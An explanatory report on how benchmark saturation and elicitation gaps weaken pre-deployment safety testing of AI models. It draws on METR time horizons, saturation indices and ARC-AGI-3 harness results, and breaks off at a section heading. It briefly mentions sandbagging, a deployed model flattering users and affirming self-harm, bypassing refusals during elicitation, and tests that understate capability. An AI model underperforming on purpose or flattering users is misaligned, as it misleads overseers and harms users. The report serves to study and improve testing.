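# How benchmark saturation and elicitation gaps affect pre-deployment testing requirements for AI models

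## What is a test before release meant to show?

Pre-deployment testing evaluates an AI model before its developer releases it to customers or the public. It mainly assesses whether the model could cause severe harm by helping with biological or chemical weapons, contributing to large cyberattacks, or acting outside its operators' control. By April 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all published safety frameworks that commit them to such tests. Legislators have also imposed testing duties; the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. A pre-deployment testing requirement is any such duty, whether set by statute or by a company's own policy.

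A requirement like this is only as useful as the tests developers run to meet it, and those tests can fail in two ways even when everyone follows the requirement as written. Models can improve until their scores bunch near the test's maximum, which researchers call saturation. A test can also draw out less than a model can do, which leaves an elicitation gap between the reported score and the score users could obtain.

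### One test, from feared harm to release

Designing a test starts with choosing a harm and a person who might cause it. In biology, that could be someone without laboratory training who wants to make and spread a pathogen. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes this stage as threat modelling, in which developers and outside experts set out how the harm could come about. The choice of person matters as much as the choice of harm. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno compares the harm to a gate at some height and the actor's resources to a ladder. A state laboratory already has most of the rungs and a novice has very few, so a model is dangerous to the extent that it supplies the missing ones. It can't supply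 some of them, such as the centrifuges needed to enrich uranium.

Next the experts look for a bottleneck, an ability whose absence currently stops this actor. For the novice they might choose practical laboratory skill, such as working out why an experiment failed and what to change. Nobody can responsibly test the harmful act itself, so the developer writes proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that draw on the same skill. The link between the exercise and the harm is an assumption until somebody validates it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote after about a year of such testing, says that proxies need careful validation with domain experts.

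In practice, developers use large and rather untidy batteries of proxies. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 (the report that a developer publishes alongside a model), Anthropic lists ten biological evaluations, including long-form virology tasks, a test of evading DNA-order screening, sessions with expert "red teamers" who probe the model by hand, and an uplift trial, which compares people working with the model to people working without it. The mechanics are easier to see in a simpler case, so suppose there is a single test of 100 laboratory troubleshooting tasks.

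A bare model only produces text, so testers build a harness around it, which is software that supplies instructions, tools, memory and a number of attempts. Choosing these well is part of elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability. The AI Security Institute's list of elicitation methods includes prompt wording, model settings, extra training on similar material, tool access, and ways around the model's own refusals. How much effort is enough again depends on the actor. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to match what realistic adversaries could achieve with their resources.

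Testers then score the model's answers. A program can mark answers that are simply right or wrong. Human experts grade answers to open questions, or another language model does so using a rubric that experts wrote. If the model solves 30 of the 100 tasks, that score means little unless it can be compared with a baseline, such as the score of professional virologists or of an earlier model, and with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a policy calls for stronger safeguards or forbids release.

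Policies tend to describe that level in words, for instance as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds who want to build a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum describes turning these words into a number as one of the hardest parts of the exercise. One common choice is expert level, on the reasoning that if a novice using the model still performs well below a trained virologist, the bottleneck is still in place. In the example, suppose a rule sets the threshold at 50 solved tasks. If a model solves 50 or more, the developer must add stronger safeguards before release. A model that solves 30 can be released without them.

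In practice, a capability threshold often serves more as a warning than as a final judgment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes thresholds as points that may call for further assessment, better safeguards, or both. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* attached an "alert threshold" to "early warning evaluations", which the company ran to check whether a model was approaching a critical level of capability. A later version (Google DeepMind, 2025) kept those evaluations and added an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

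Tests are staged this way largely because thorough ones are expensive. The AI Security Institute planned three tiers: automated tests that take a few days, tests with manual work that take one to two weeks, and several weeks of full expert red-teaming, sometimes with uplift studies. Each later tier would start only if the one before it found something worrying. Developers may also stop after the least expensive tests if a new model scores consistently lower than an older one they already judged safe to release.

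### Capability, safeguards and propensity

The troubleshooting test is a capability evaluation, meaning it measures what a model can do when the model or its user tries. The developer passes if the model scores low.

A safeguard evaluation tests the barriers between an ability and the people who would misuse it. Testers act as attackers by requesting harmful help and trying to trick the model or the filters around it. The developer wants a high refusal rate, but even a very high rate is less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, cites a competition in which participants found over 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 commercial AI systems.

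A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model for programming, distinguishes the tasks a model can complete (its capabilities) from the behaviours it may exhibit while completing them. Its one propensity test looked for dishonest answers, meaning those that contradict knowledge the model acquired in training. A model passes such a test if it rarely misbehaves during it, but it may misbehave more often after release. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's evaluations in April 2025 failed to catch GPT-4o's strong tendency to flatter users, and the model went on to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

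Whether a refusal is a good result depends on what the test is meant to show. Suppose the model in the example solved 30 tasks and declined the other 70 on safety grounds. That might be an excellent result for a test of safeguards, but it is a nearly useless measure of capability, because a user who gets past the refusals may be able to get the other 70 answers. This is why the AI Security Institute wants access to a "helpful only" version of each model as well as the public one, and the ability to switch off safeguards.

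A good result on propensity does not make up for a bad one on capability. Musheno points out that an obedient model can be dangerous in the hands of a criminal, and that a model may be disobedient but too weak to do much damage.

### Why the test has to rule something out

Release without stronger safeguards is defensible only if the model lacks the ability in question, or has too little of it to matter. The developer therefore runs the capability test to rule the ability out by showing, with stated confidence, that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* uses the heading "ASL-4 rule-out evaluations" for such tests, where ASL-4 is a tier of the company's safety policy. The burden of proof is on the developer because missing the ability would put it within reach of everyone who can use the model, while a false alarm would lead to some extra testing or unnecessary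 safeguards.

Unfortunately, tests are much better at showing that a model has a capability than at showing that it lacks one. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical definition under which a system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The paper also separates competence, which is having the ability, from performance, which is showing it. If a model reliably solves a task whose answer it hasn't already seen, its performance establishes its competence. But failure doesn't establish that the model lacks the skill, because poor instructions, a missing tool, too few attempts, a refusal, or deliberate underperformance (which researchers call sandbagging) can produce the same score.

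So the 30 solved tasks in the example settle something and the 70 unsolved ones settle much less. They show that this model, in this harness, with this many attempts, did not solve them. To get from "solved 30" to "below 50", the developer needs a further premise: that no relevant user could get another 20 tasks out of the same model with better tools or more patience. The score can't supply that premise. Support has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from evidence of how hard the testers tried and from a safety margin, a distance kept between the score and the line to allow for error and later improvement. (Chance adds a further doubt, since a second run might not return exactly 30.)

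How much a test can show is disputed. Casper and colleagues write that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. The AI Security Institute thought the science too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe, and admitted that its own elicitation fell far short of what a motivated user could achieve. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that outside testers frequently get restricted access to the model, little information and little time. They argue that wider access would reduce false negatives, in which a test misses an ability the model has. The Frontier Model Forum also concedes that a model that fails a test with today's tools may pass it with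 tools that appear next year.

The claim that current tests can't rule out a harmful capability seems too strong if taken literally, because it would invalidate every capability test, including one on a small model that cannot troubleshoot anything. The Frontier Model Forum argues, surely rightly, that when a model is far from a threshold, even a large measurement error would not bring it near. A model that solves 2 of the 100 tasks would have to be able to solve 25 times as many to reach the threshold of 50. For a model that solves 30, the margin is 20 tasks, and whether that is enough depends almost entirely on the quality of the elicitation. Few people would want to rely on the margin for a model that solves 45. Ruling out a capability therefore gets harder as models approach the threshold, which is also where the decision matters most.

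### A principle, or a named test and a score

Who sets the 100 tasks and the threshold of 50 depends on how the requirement is worded. A legislator can state a general principle, such as that developers must evaluate for serious risks using up-to-date methods. Or the law can specify the test and the score, requiring developers to run these 100 tasks and add stronger safeguards if a model scores 50 or more. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, compare the choice to traffic law, which may require drivers to keep to "a reasonable speed" or to 70 miles per hour. There are many options between the two. A law might list the kinds of ability that developers must test and require independent testers, but leave the methods open.

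If a rule names a specific test, the developer knows in advance what will count. An inspector can check the result without much expertise, as with a speed limit, because it only takes comparing the 30 tasks a model solved, say, with a threshold of 50. But the rule's drafters must know which test will still be informative when the next models arrive. Naming the test also gives the developer a target, and Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen diesel scandal as a warning that firms may game such targets.

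A rule that states a principle stays useful longer than one that names a specific test. It also lets a regulator ask questions that a named test would rule out, such as why the harness allowed only one attempt per task, or why the threshold is 50 rather than 25. But someone has to ask those questions case by case, and the developer, who benefits from an easy test, is the first to decide what counts as up to date. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI illustrates the difficulty. As Charnock and colleagues observe, it calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators without specifying what that means in practice.

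For model evaluations, Schuett and colleagues favor the principle, at least for now. Their main reason is that elicitation techniques are new, the best ones differ from model to model, and a developer's own staff know them better than any official, so a detailed rule could soon be obsolete. They attach conditions: regulators and third parties should watch closely how developers comply, governments should urgently build up expertise, and the rules should probably become more specific over time. They would also make the duty to report information quite specific from the start. They assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, so their argument depends heavily on these conditions. Without oversight, a principle would let developers choose their own tests and judge the results themselves.

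Both wordings still face the two problems named at the outset. Once the test is saturated, with every new model solving at least 95 of the 100 tasks, testers can no longer use the score to rule out dangerous capability or to tell a model slightly beyond the danger point from one far beyond it. A developer bound to the named test must keep running it even though the score is no longer useful, while a developer bound only by the principle must find a harder test, which may not exist yet.

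The elicitation gap can let a model pass when it should not. Suppose the model that solved 30 tasks for its developer could solve 55 for users with a better harness. The gap is 25 tasks, and the model belongs above the threshold. The developer has complied with the rule as written, but the model is released without the safeguards the rule was meant to secure.

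## When is a benchmark saturated, and what can it no longer show?

A rule for when to replace a benchmark needs a more precise definition of saturation than scores bunching near the maximum. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models cluster at a lower score, such as 40%, the benchmark has stagnated. It may become useful again when a new kind of model scores well above the rest, whereas a saturated benchmark leaves a better model little room to score higher.

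This definition does not depend on human performance. Models can outperform people on a test and still differ measurably from one another, so the test remains useful for comparing them.

### An index of saturation

To measure how tightly the scores cluster, Akhtar and colleagues take the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, both written as fractions. They compare the difference with its standard error (SE), which is roughly the size of difference that chance alone would produce on a test of limited length:

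SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n ]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

If the five models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the difference grows relative to the noise, the index falls towards 0. The paper counts an index of at least 0.7 as high and at least 0.9 as very high.

By default, the paper sets n to the square root of the number of test items rather than the number itself. Suppose the best model scores 95% on a test of 400 items and the fifth best scores 93%.

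| Value of n | Standard error | R | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (square root, the default) | 7.5 points | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| 400 (every item) | 1.7 points | 1.19 | 0.24 |

The same scores on the same test count as very high saturation in one row and low saturation in the other. The study uses the square root of the item count because a few of its benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of items, and the full count would make them look unsaturated simply for being large. The drawback is that a test of 400 items is treated as if it had 20.

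Akhtar and colleagues tested how much this choice matters by replacing the square root with the full count. The order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five bands. So the index is a decent guide to which of two benchmarks is closer to saturation, but it would make a poor legal threshold. A rule that retired any test with an index above 0.7 would depend heavily on a technical choice that few legislators would notice.

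An index of 0.24 also doesn't mean that the test can separate the two models. By the paper's criterion, a difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count. That is about 3.3 points in the second row, and the models are only 2 points apart. Math-500, a set of competition problems, shows the same thing with real scores. Its top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%, and its index is 0.92. With the full item count, the formula gives about 0.14, though it's hard to believe the test has much left to show.

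The index also leaves out half of the definition, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. The top model is therefore always at the ceiling, however low it scores. LiveBench, a general test whose makers regularly refresh the questions, gets an index of 0.99 with top scores of about 79%, which the paper describes as stagnation. Anyone using the index for a safety decision would have to check separately how high the scores are.

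### What happened to sixty benchmarks

The study applies the index to 60 text-based benchmarks. The candidates came from widely cited papers and from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. A benchmark from the developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them. The team then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, including its age, its size, who wrote the questions and whether the answers were public.

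Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation. Since the index can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, scores on some of the 29 may have stalled well below the ceiling, as they did on LiveBench.

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analysed all the properties together. The raw trend with age is modest and not statistically significant. About 43% of benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with about 55% of those more than five years old. The figure for the newer benchmarks is more worrying. Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly a result of the formula, because having more items reduces the standard error, which lowers the index. The advice to build larger tests still seems sound, because a longer test can distinguish between models that are closer in ability.

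The study found no evidence that private benchmarks take longer to saturate, but only four of the 60 were private, too few to reveal much short of a very large effect. A better reading is that secrecy guards against memorised answers but doesn't prevent saturation once models have learned to solve the tasks. Open-ended answers didn't delay saturation either. Benchmarks with expert-written questions seemed somewhat less saturated than others of the same age.

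Most tests in the sample measure general ability in language, mathematics and programming. None is dedicated to biological weapons or hacking, so the count of 29 can't be applied directly to the tests used to decide whether a model is safe to release.

### Ranking models and ruling out a danger

For a release decision, whether a test can rule out a dangerous ability matters more than whether it can rank the best models. A test can do one without the other, as the test of 100 laboratory tasks with a threshold of 50 shows.

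A stagnated benchmark can still work well for ruling out a danger. Suppose the five best models all solve between 29 and 31 tasks, about 20 below the threshold. The test can't rank them, but if the testers tried hard enough to draw out the models' abilities, the developer can rule out the danger for all five.

Suppose one model solves 70 tasks and another solves 85. The test ranks them well, and the index would show nothing wrong. But the developer can't use the test to rule out the ability in either model, because it stopped being useful for that at 50 tasks, long before it saturated. The scores still indicate how far past that threshold each model is, which may help the developer decide how strong the safeguards should be.

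Once a model solves 97 tasks, the benchmark can no longer show how much a successor has improved, since one that solves 98 may be marginally or vastly better. If a company's policy has a higher threshold for more dangerous models, the benchmark can't show whether either model has reached it.

The example makes the testers' job easier by putting the danger line inside the test, whereas real tests are often easier than the harm they stand for. Answering a virology quiz, for instance, is much easier than making a virus. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, written when these tests were starting to saturate, describes the reasoning companies relied on, which was that a model that can't do well on a biology quiz can hardly help build a weapon. This reasoning works as long as models fail the quiz. When they ace it, the developer loses the ability to rank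 them and to rule out the danger at about the same time.

A model with a perfect score is not necessarily dangerous. If a harm requires knowledge of virology, a model without that knowledge can't help cause it, but a model with the knowledge may still lack everything else the harm requires. Transformer rightly concludes that saturation leaves developers needing another way to show that their models are not dangerous. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, makes a similar point about hacking tests in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. He says they cover only the fundamentals and are very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

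There is some evidence that high benchmark scores overstate what models do in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed on 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while estimates based on benchmarks give lengths more than 30 times greater. Part of this difference arises because the company tasks are timed by the company's own experts, who work much faster than the outsiders who set benchmark times. The 80% standard also suits employees better than attackers, since an attacker who can retry many times may be content with a 10% success rate.

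A saturated refusal test, unlike a saturated capability test, supports the release of every model, because a high score is a pass. Suppose testers send 100 harmful requests and every current model declines at least 99. All the models pass, but the result doesn't show which would keep refusing a determined attacker and which would comply when somebody rewords the request. Developers have a reason to replace a capability test once it no longer supports a release, but the people who run a saturated refusal test have little reason to look for a harder one.

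### How long hard tests last

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, observed that individual benchmarks were saturating increasingly quickly. Tests of biological knowledge show the same trend. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions written so that a web search wouldn't give the answers. According to the publication *Transformer*, models reached human level on it within a year of its release in 2023. LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology, appeared in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its task of correcting errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access.

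Neither test was saturated at that point under the definition above, because scores can rise above human level. But if the threshold is expert performance, as it often is, a test can no longer rule anything out once a model matches the experts. OpenAI used both tests to assess biological risk, and Anthropic used GPQA.

The same has happened in mathematics. Epoch AI, a research institute, launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath problems in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

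In cybersecurity, Slater told Axios that Armadin's agents beat every public benchmark within four weeks, and that his company considered them useless by the end of 2025. Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, so he has an interest in making this claim. The agents had additional training and help from human experts, which makes the result more relevant to a safety test because a well-funded attacker could do the same. Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which Axios quotes, says that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

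A statute that named one of these tests would probably have been out of date within a year or two of taking effect.

### Faulty items and a false ceiling

The highest score a model can honestly reach may be well below 100%, because some test items are flawed. SWE-bench Verified asks models to repair faults in real software and checks the repairs automatically. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models frequently fail have checks that reject working solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of these tasks, out of 500 in the benchmark, and found flawed checks in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. A model that repaired everything correctly could therefore lose as many as 16 percentage points, and an observer might conclude that progress had stalled at 84%.

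Wrong answer keys in a capability test make release more likely because they lower a model's score. Suppose ten of the 100 laboratory tasks have wrong keys. A model that solves half of the 90 sound tasks scores 45, below the threshold of 50, so the developer releases it without stronger safeguards. But if the threshold was meant to be half of the tasks, the model reached it on the tasks with correct keys.

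Prior exposure to the questions has the opposite effect, because a model that has memorised answers looks more able than it is. In a capability test, this produces a false alarm and makes the benchmark seem saturated too early. OpenAI also found that scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected what models had seen in training. When a benchmark has both faults, a score of 84% is hard to interpret. Very difficult tests can also contain errors. Epoch's June 2026 correction of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

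### How METR's tasks ran out

METR designed its main measure partly to avoid the problem of saturation. Instead of reporting a percentage, it asks how long a task can get before a model fails half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The organisation pays skilled professionals to do tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes an average of their successful times. It then runs each model several times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

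probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the model's "50% time horizon". It describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works.

A time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but METR still needs tasks long enough for models to fail. METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January 2026 from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was completing over 80% of the suite. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an upper confidence bound near 60 hours.

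Suppose a policy demanded stronger safeguards for any model that could do a working week's worth of software work, or 40 hours. The estimate of 12 hours is comfortably below that line and the upper bound is well above it. On this evidence a developer could not rule the ability out. (Anthropic did conclude that the model was below its own threshold for automating research, and relied on a survey of its staff.)

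The interval is so wide because most of the 228 tasks barely affect it. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the position of the curve depends mainly on tasks where the model succeeds about half the time. It also explains that the uncertainty is lopsided because there are plenty of short tasks to rule out a horizon of two hours, but hardly any long ones to rule out 50 hours.

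With so few tasks at the longest lengths, small decisions in the analysis matter. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that leaving out the tasks whose details were public reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, largely because the model had done very well on a handful of them. Crediting the model with success on every task under 15 minutes lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to nine, even though this change can only improve its record. The original estimate was higher because a few failures on trivial tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

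The human times are also uncertain. METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. The March analysis suggests that about one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. Correcting for this might lower the best models' time horizons by around 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

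Most of these corrections lower the estimate, which is somewhat reassuring. But ruling out a danger depends on the upper bound, and only more long tasks can lower that reliably. METR had already faced this problem with Claude Opus 4.5, whose time horizon it first estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper bound of more than 20 hours. METR said it did not believe the upper bound, partly because of its experience with the model. That judgment was probably reasonable, but the test results did not establish it.

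In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". It also added a notice to its tracker that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, and none was longer than 30 hours. The suite could still show that the model was highly capable, but it could no longer put a useful upper limit on the model's ability.

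*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which uses a different set of benchmarks, is an extreme case. It estimates how long a task GPT-6 Astra can manage without writing out its reasoning. The model scores at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. The central estimate is 7.2 hours, but the interval starts at 13 minutes and has no upper limit.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in human task times included, and found that the doubling rate of time horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, of a size the author considers plausible, would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So METR's data are good evidence that models are improving quickly, but much weaker evidence that a given model is below a given threshold, which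 is what a testing requirement usually needs to establish.

Extrapolating past the longest tasks is also risky because equal proportional increases in task length need not bring equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined METR's 228 tasks and found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody can check how difficulty changes with length beyond the longest tasks.

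### The price of new tasks, and a forecast for 2027

The obvious remedy is to write longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. One estimate from early 2026 is that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would easily cost more than a million dollars. That works out to 3,200 hours at over $300 an hour, which presumably allows for expensive specialists or failed attempts. The estimate doesn't include the cost of writing the tasks.

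A million dollars is a lot for a university group but very little for a company that trains frontier models, for which time is the harder constraint. METR's original 2025 paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but the recent doubling time is closer to four months. At that pace, if a new suite takes eight months to write, check and time, the models tested on it will have horizons four times as long as those of the models it was designed for.

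METR published an update with a replacement suite on 20 November 2026, six months after warning about the 16-hour limit. The full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new suite contains much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The human times for the added tasks are estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites an account from The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, have time horizons of about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

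If the figures are right, a model at 40 hours in November 2026 would have successors at 160 hours, about a month of work, some seven months later. Unless the new suite has a good number of tasks longer than 160 hours, it will be saturated, like the old one, by the middle of 2027.

This is close to a forecast from early 2026 that, if progress continues at its current rate, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in frontier models. The forecast came true for METR's January 2026 suite within months.

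Its condition about the rate of progress may prove too cautious. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own index of benchmark results had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The evidence is hard to assess because, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important parts. METR, which spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

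The best case against the forecast comes from METR's November update, which included tasks that call for judgment. Models had to design new evaluations in one task, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models assessed philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. A model that can't design a useful evaluation is probably not ready to run AI research by itself, so a low score on such a task is some evidence against that danger. Scores on these 2026 tests still have plenty of room to rise.

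Tests of judgment would not help much with the other dangers. A model may be a poor judge of philosophical arguments and still find weaknesses in a power company's network, or explain to a novice why a cell culture died. People also have to mark these tests, which makes them slow to run before a release. The forecast looks more likely right than wrong for tests that a computer can mark. Whether it holds for every benchmark and every danger depends on how fast judgment improves compared with the skills that a computer can check, and METR's figures for the pace at Anthropic cover only the checkable skills.

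## How far can a test understate what a model can do?

A harder test can cure saturation, but it won't help if the testers' method leaves part of the model's ability unused. For one model and one test, the elicitation gap at date t is

gap(t) = max { S(m) : m ∈ M(t) } − S(m₀)

Here S(m) is the model's score under method m, m₀ is the method the testers used, and M(t) is the set of methods available to the relevant users at date t. A method covers everything around the model: the prompt, the tools, the harness, the computing budget, the number of attempts, any further training, and any way of bypassing the safeguards. In the laboratory example, the gap was 55 − 30, or 25 tasks.

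The gap can also be negative, meaning that testers get more out of the model than any relevant user could. A score below the threshold is then strong evidence that the model is safe in this respect, so a developer who wants to rule out a capability should aim for a negative gap.

The testers' score stays fixed after release, but M(t), the best available score, changes even if the model doesn't. It rises when somebody publishes a better harness, computing gets cheaper, or a user finds a way around the refusals. A developer who runs the model on its own servers can sometimes take a method away, for instance by blocking a trick that gets past the filters. Nobody can do that for an open-weight model, because anyone can download and keep its parameters.

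### Early measurements

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues collected results on techniques that improve a model after its initial training. They sorted the techniques into five kinds: tools, prompts, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for further training. They compared the techniques by how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with the technique as a model trained with C′ performs without it, the "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C.

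| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Showing a few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking the model to think step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| Training it to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | unchanged |
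| Agent scaffold with memory and self-correction | over 10 on a programming benchmark | about 80 times |
| Generating 100 answers and letting a second model pick one | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |

Any further training a technique needed typically cost less than 1% of the original training, so people who could not afford to build a frontier model could still improve one.

Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. The figures are also too old to apply to current models. Developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools, so some of what counted as an enhancement in 2023 is part of the model before testing starts. Testers today can't include techniques that haven't been discovered yet, just as testers in 2022 couldn't include step-by-step prompting if they had never heard of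 it.

Tools still make a large difference on some tasks. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, compares models with and without tools for searching a fixed collection of evidence. With tools, accuracy on one family of tasks rose from near zero to about two-thirds, though the effect varied greatly between families. A tool can also be nearly useless. When OpenAI gave a model a web browser for hacking exercises, the model didn't try to browse 74% of the time.

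### One model, two harnesses

The clearest recent evidence on harnesses comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that models must work out without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described why its GPT-5.6 Sol model had done so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to figure out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

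OpenAI made this measurement itself and had an interest in a better score. But it already used both settings in ChatGPT and in its programming product, so the official test had been measuring the model under worse conditions than those in which ordinary customers used it.

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* provided better evidence by giving results for a newer model under two harnesses on the same day. The "Standard" harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses the memory features the model's developer built.

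| Reasoning effort | Provider Adapter: score (rounded cost) | Standard: score (rounded cost) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% ($23,500) | 35.2% ($49,800) |
| Low | 98.0% ($21,300) | 17.5% ($38,200) |
| High | 99.9% ($18,800) | 54.8% ($40,700) |
| Maximum | 98.6% ($17,300) | 62.7% ($26,100) |

The best score is 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, a 37-point difference due to the harness and its settings. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter with reasoning switched off beats the standard harness at maximum reasoning by 34 points. It was also cheaper, so cost gave users no reason to avoid the better method.

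If a rule had required stronger safeguards at a score of 80% on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra would have been well below the threshold under one harness and far above it under the other. The example is hypothetical, since no safety rule is known to use ARC-AGI-3 and puzzle games are not dangerous. According to ARC Prize, the standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it.

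For a danger threshold, the rule should use the 99.9% score, because the test is meant to find out what users could do with the model, and users have the developer's features. The 62.7% score is fair for ranking models, where developers want high scores and a neutral harness stops them from tuning the test to suit their product. In a danger test, developers want low scores, so the neutral harness is the more lenient choice. A developer could use it exactly as required and report a score 37 points below what its customers get.

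The standard figure remains useful for comparing models, which also matters for safety. If a developer skips the expensive tests because a new model scored below an older one, both scores need to come from the same harness. Much of the press made the mistake of comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW admits that its coverage did the same.

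Some of the apparent difference between harnesses comes from the test's time limit. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied Terminal-Bench, in which models carry out tasks on a computer's command line within a set time. With GPT-5.4, two harnesses differed by 20 points, and a longer time limit eliminated the difference. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the difference shrank from 30 points to 5. More than half of all failed attempts had run out of time. The slower harness wasn't worse at the tasks, and an attacker wouldn't face the test's time limit.

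### The computing budget

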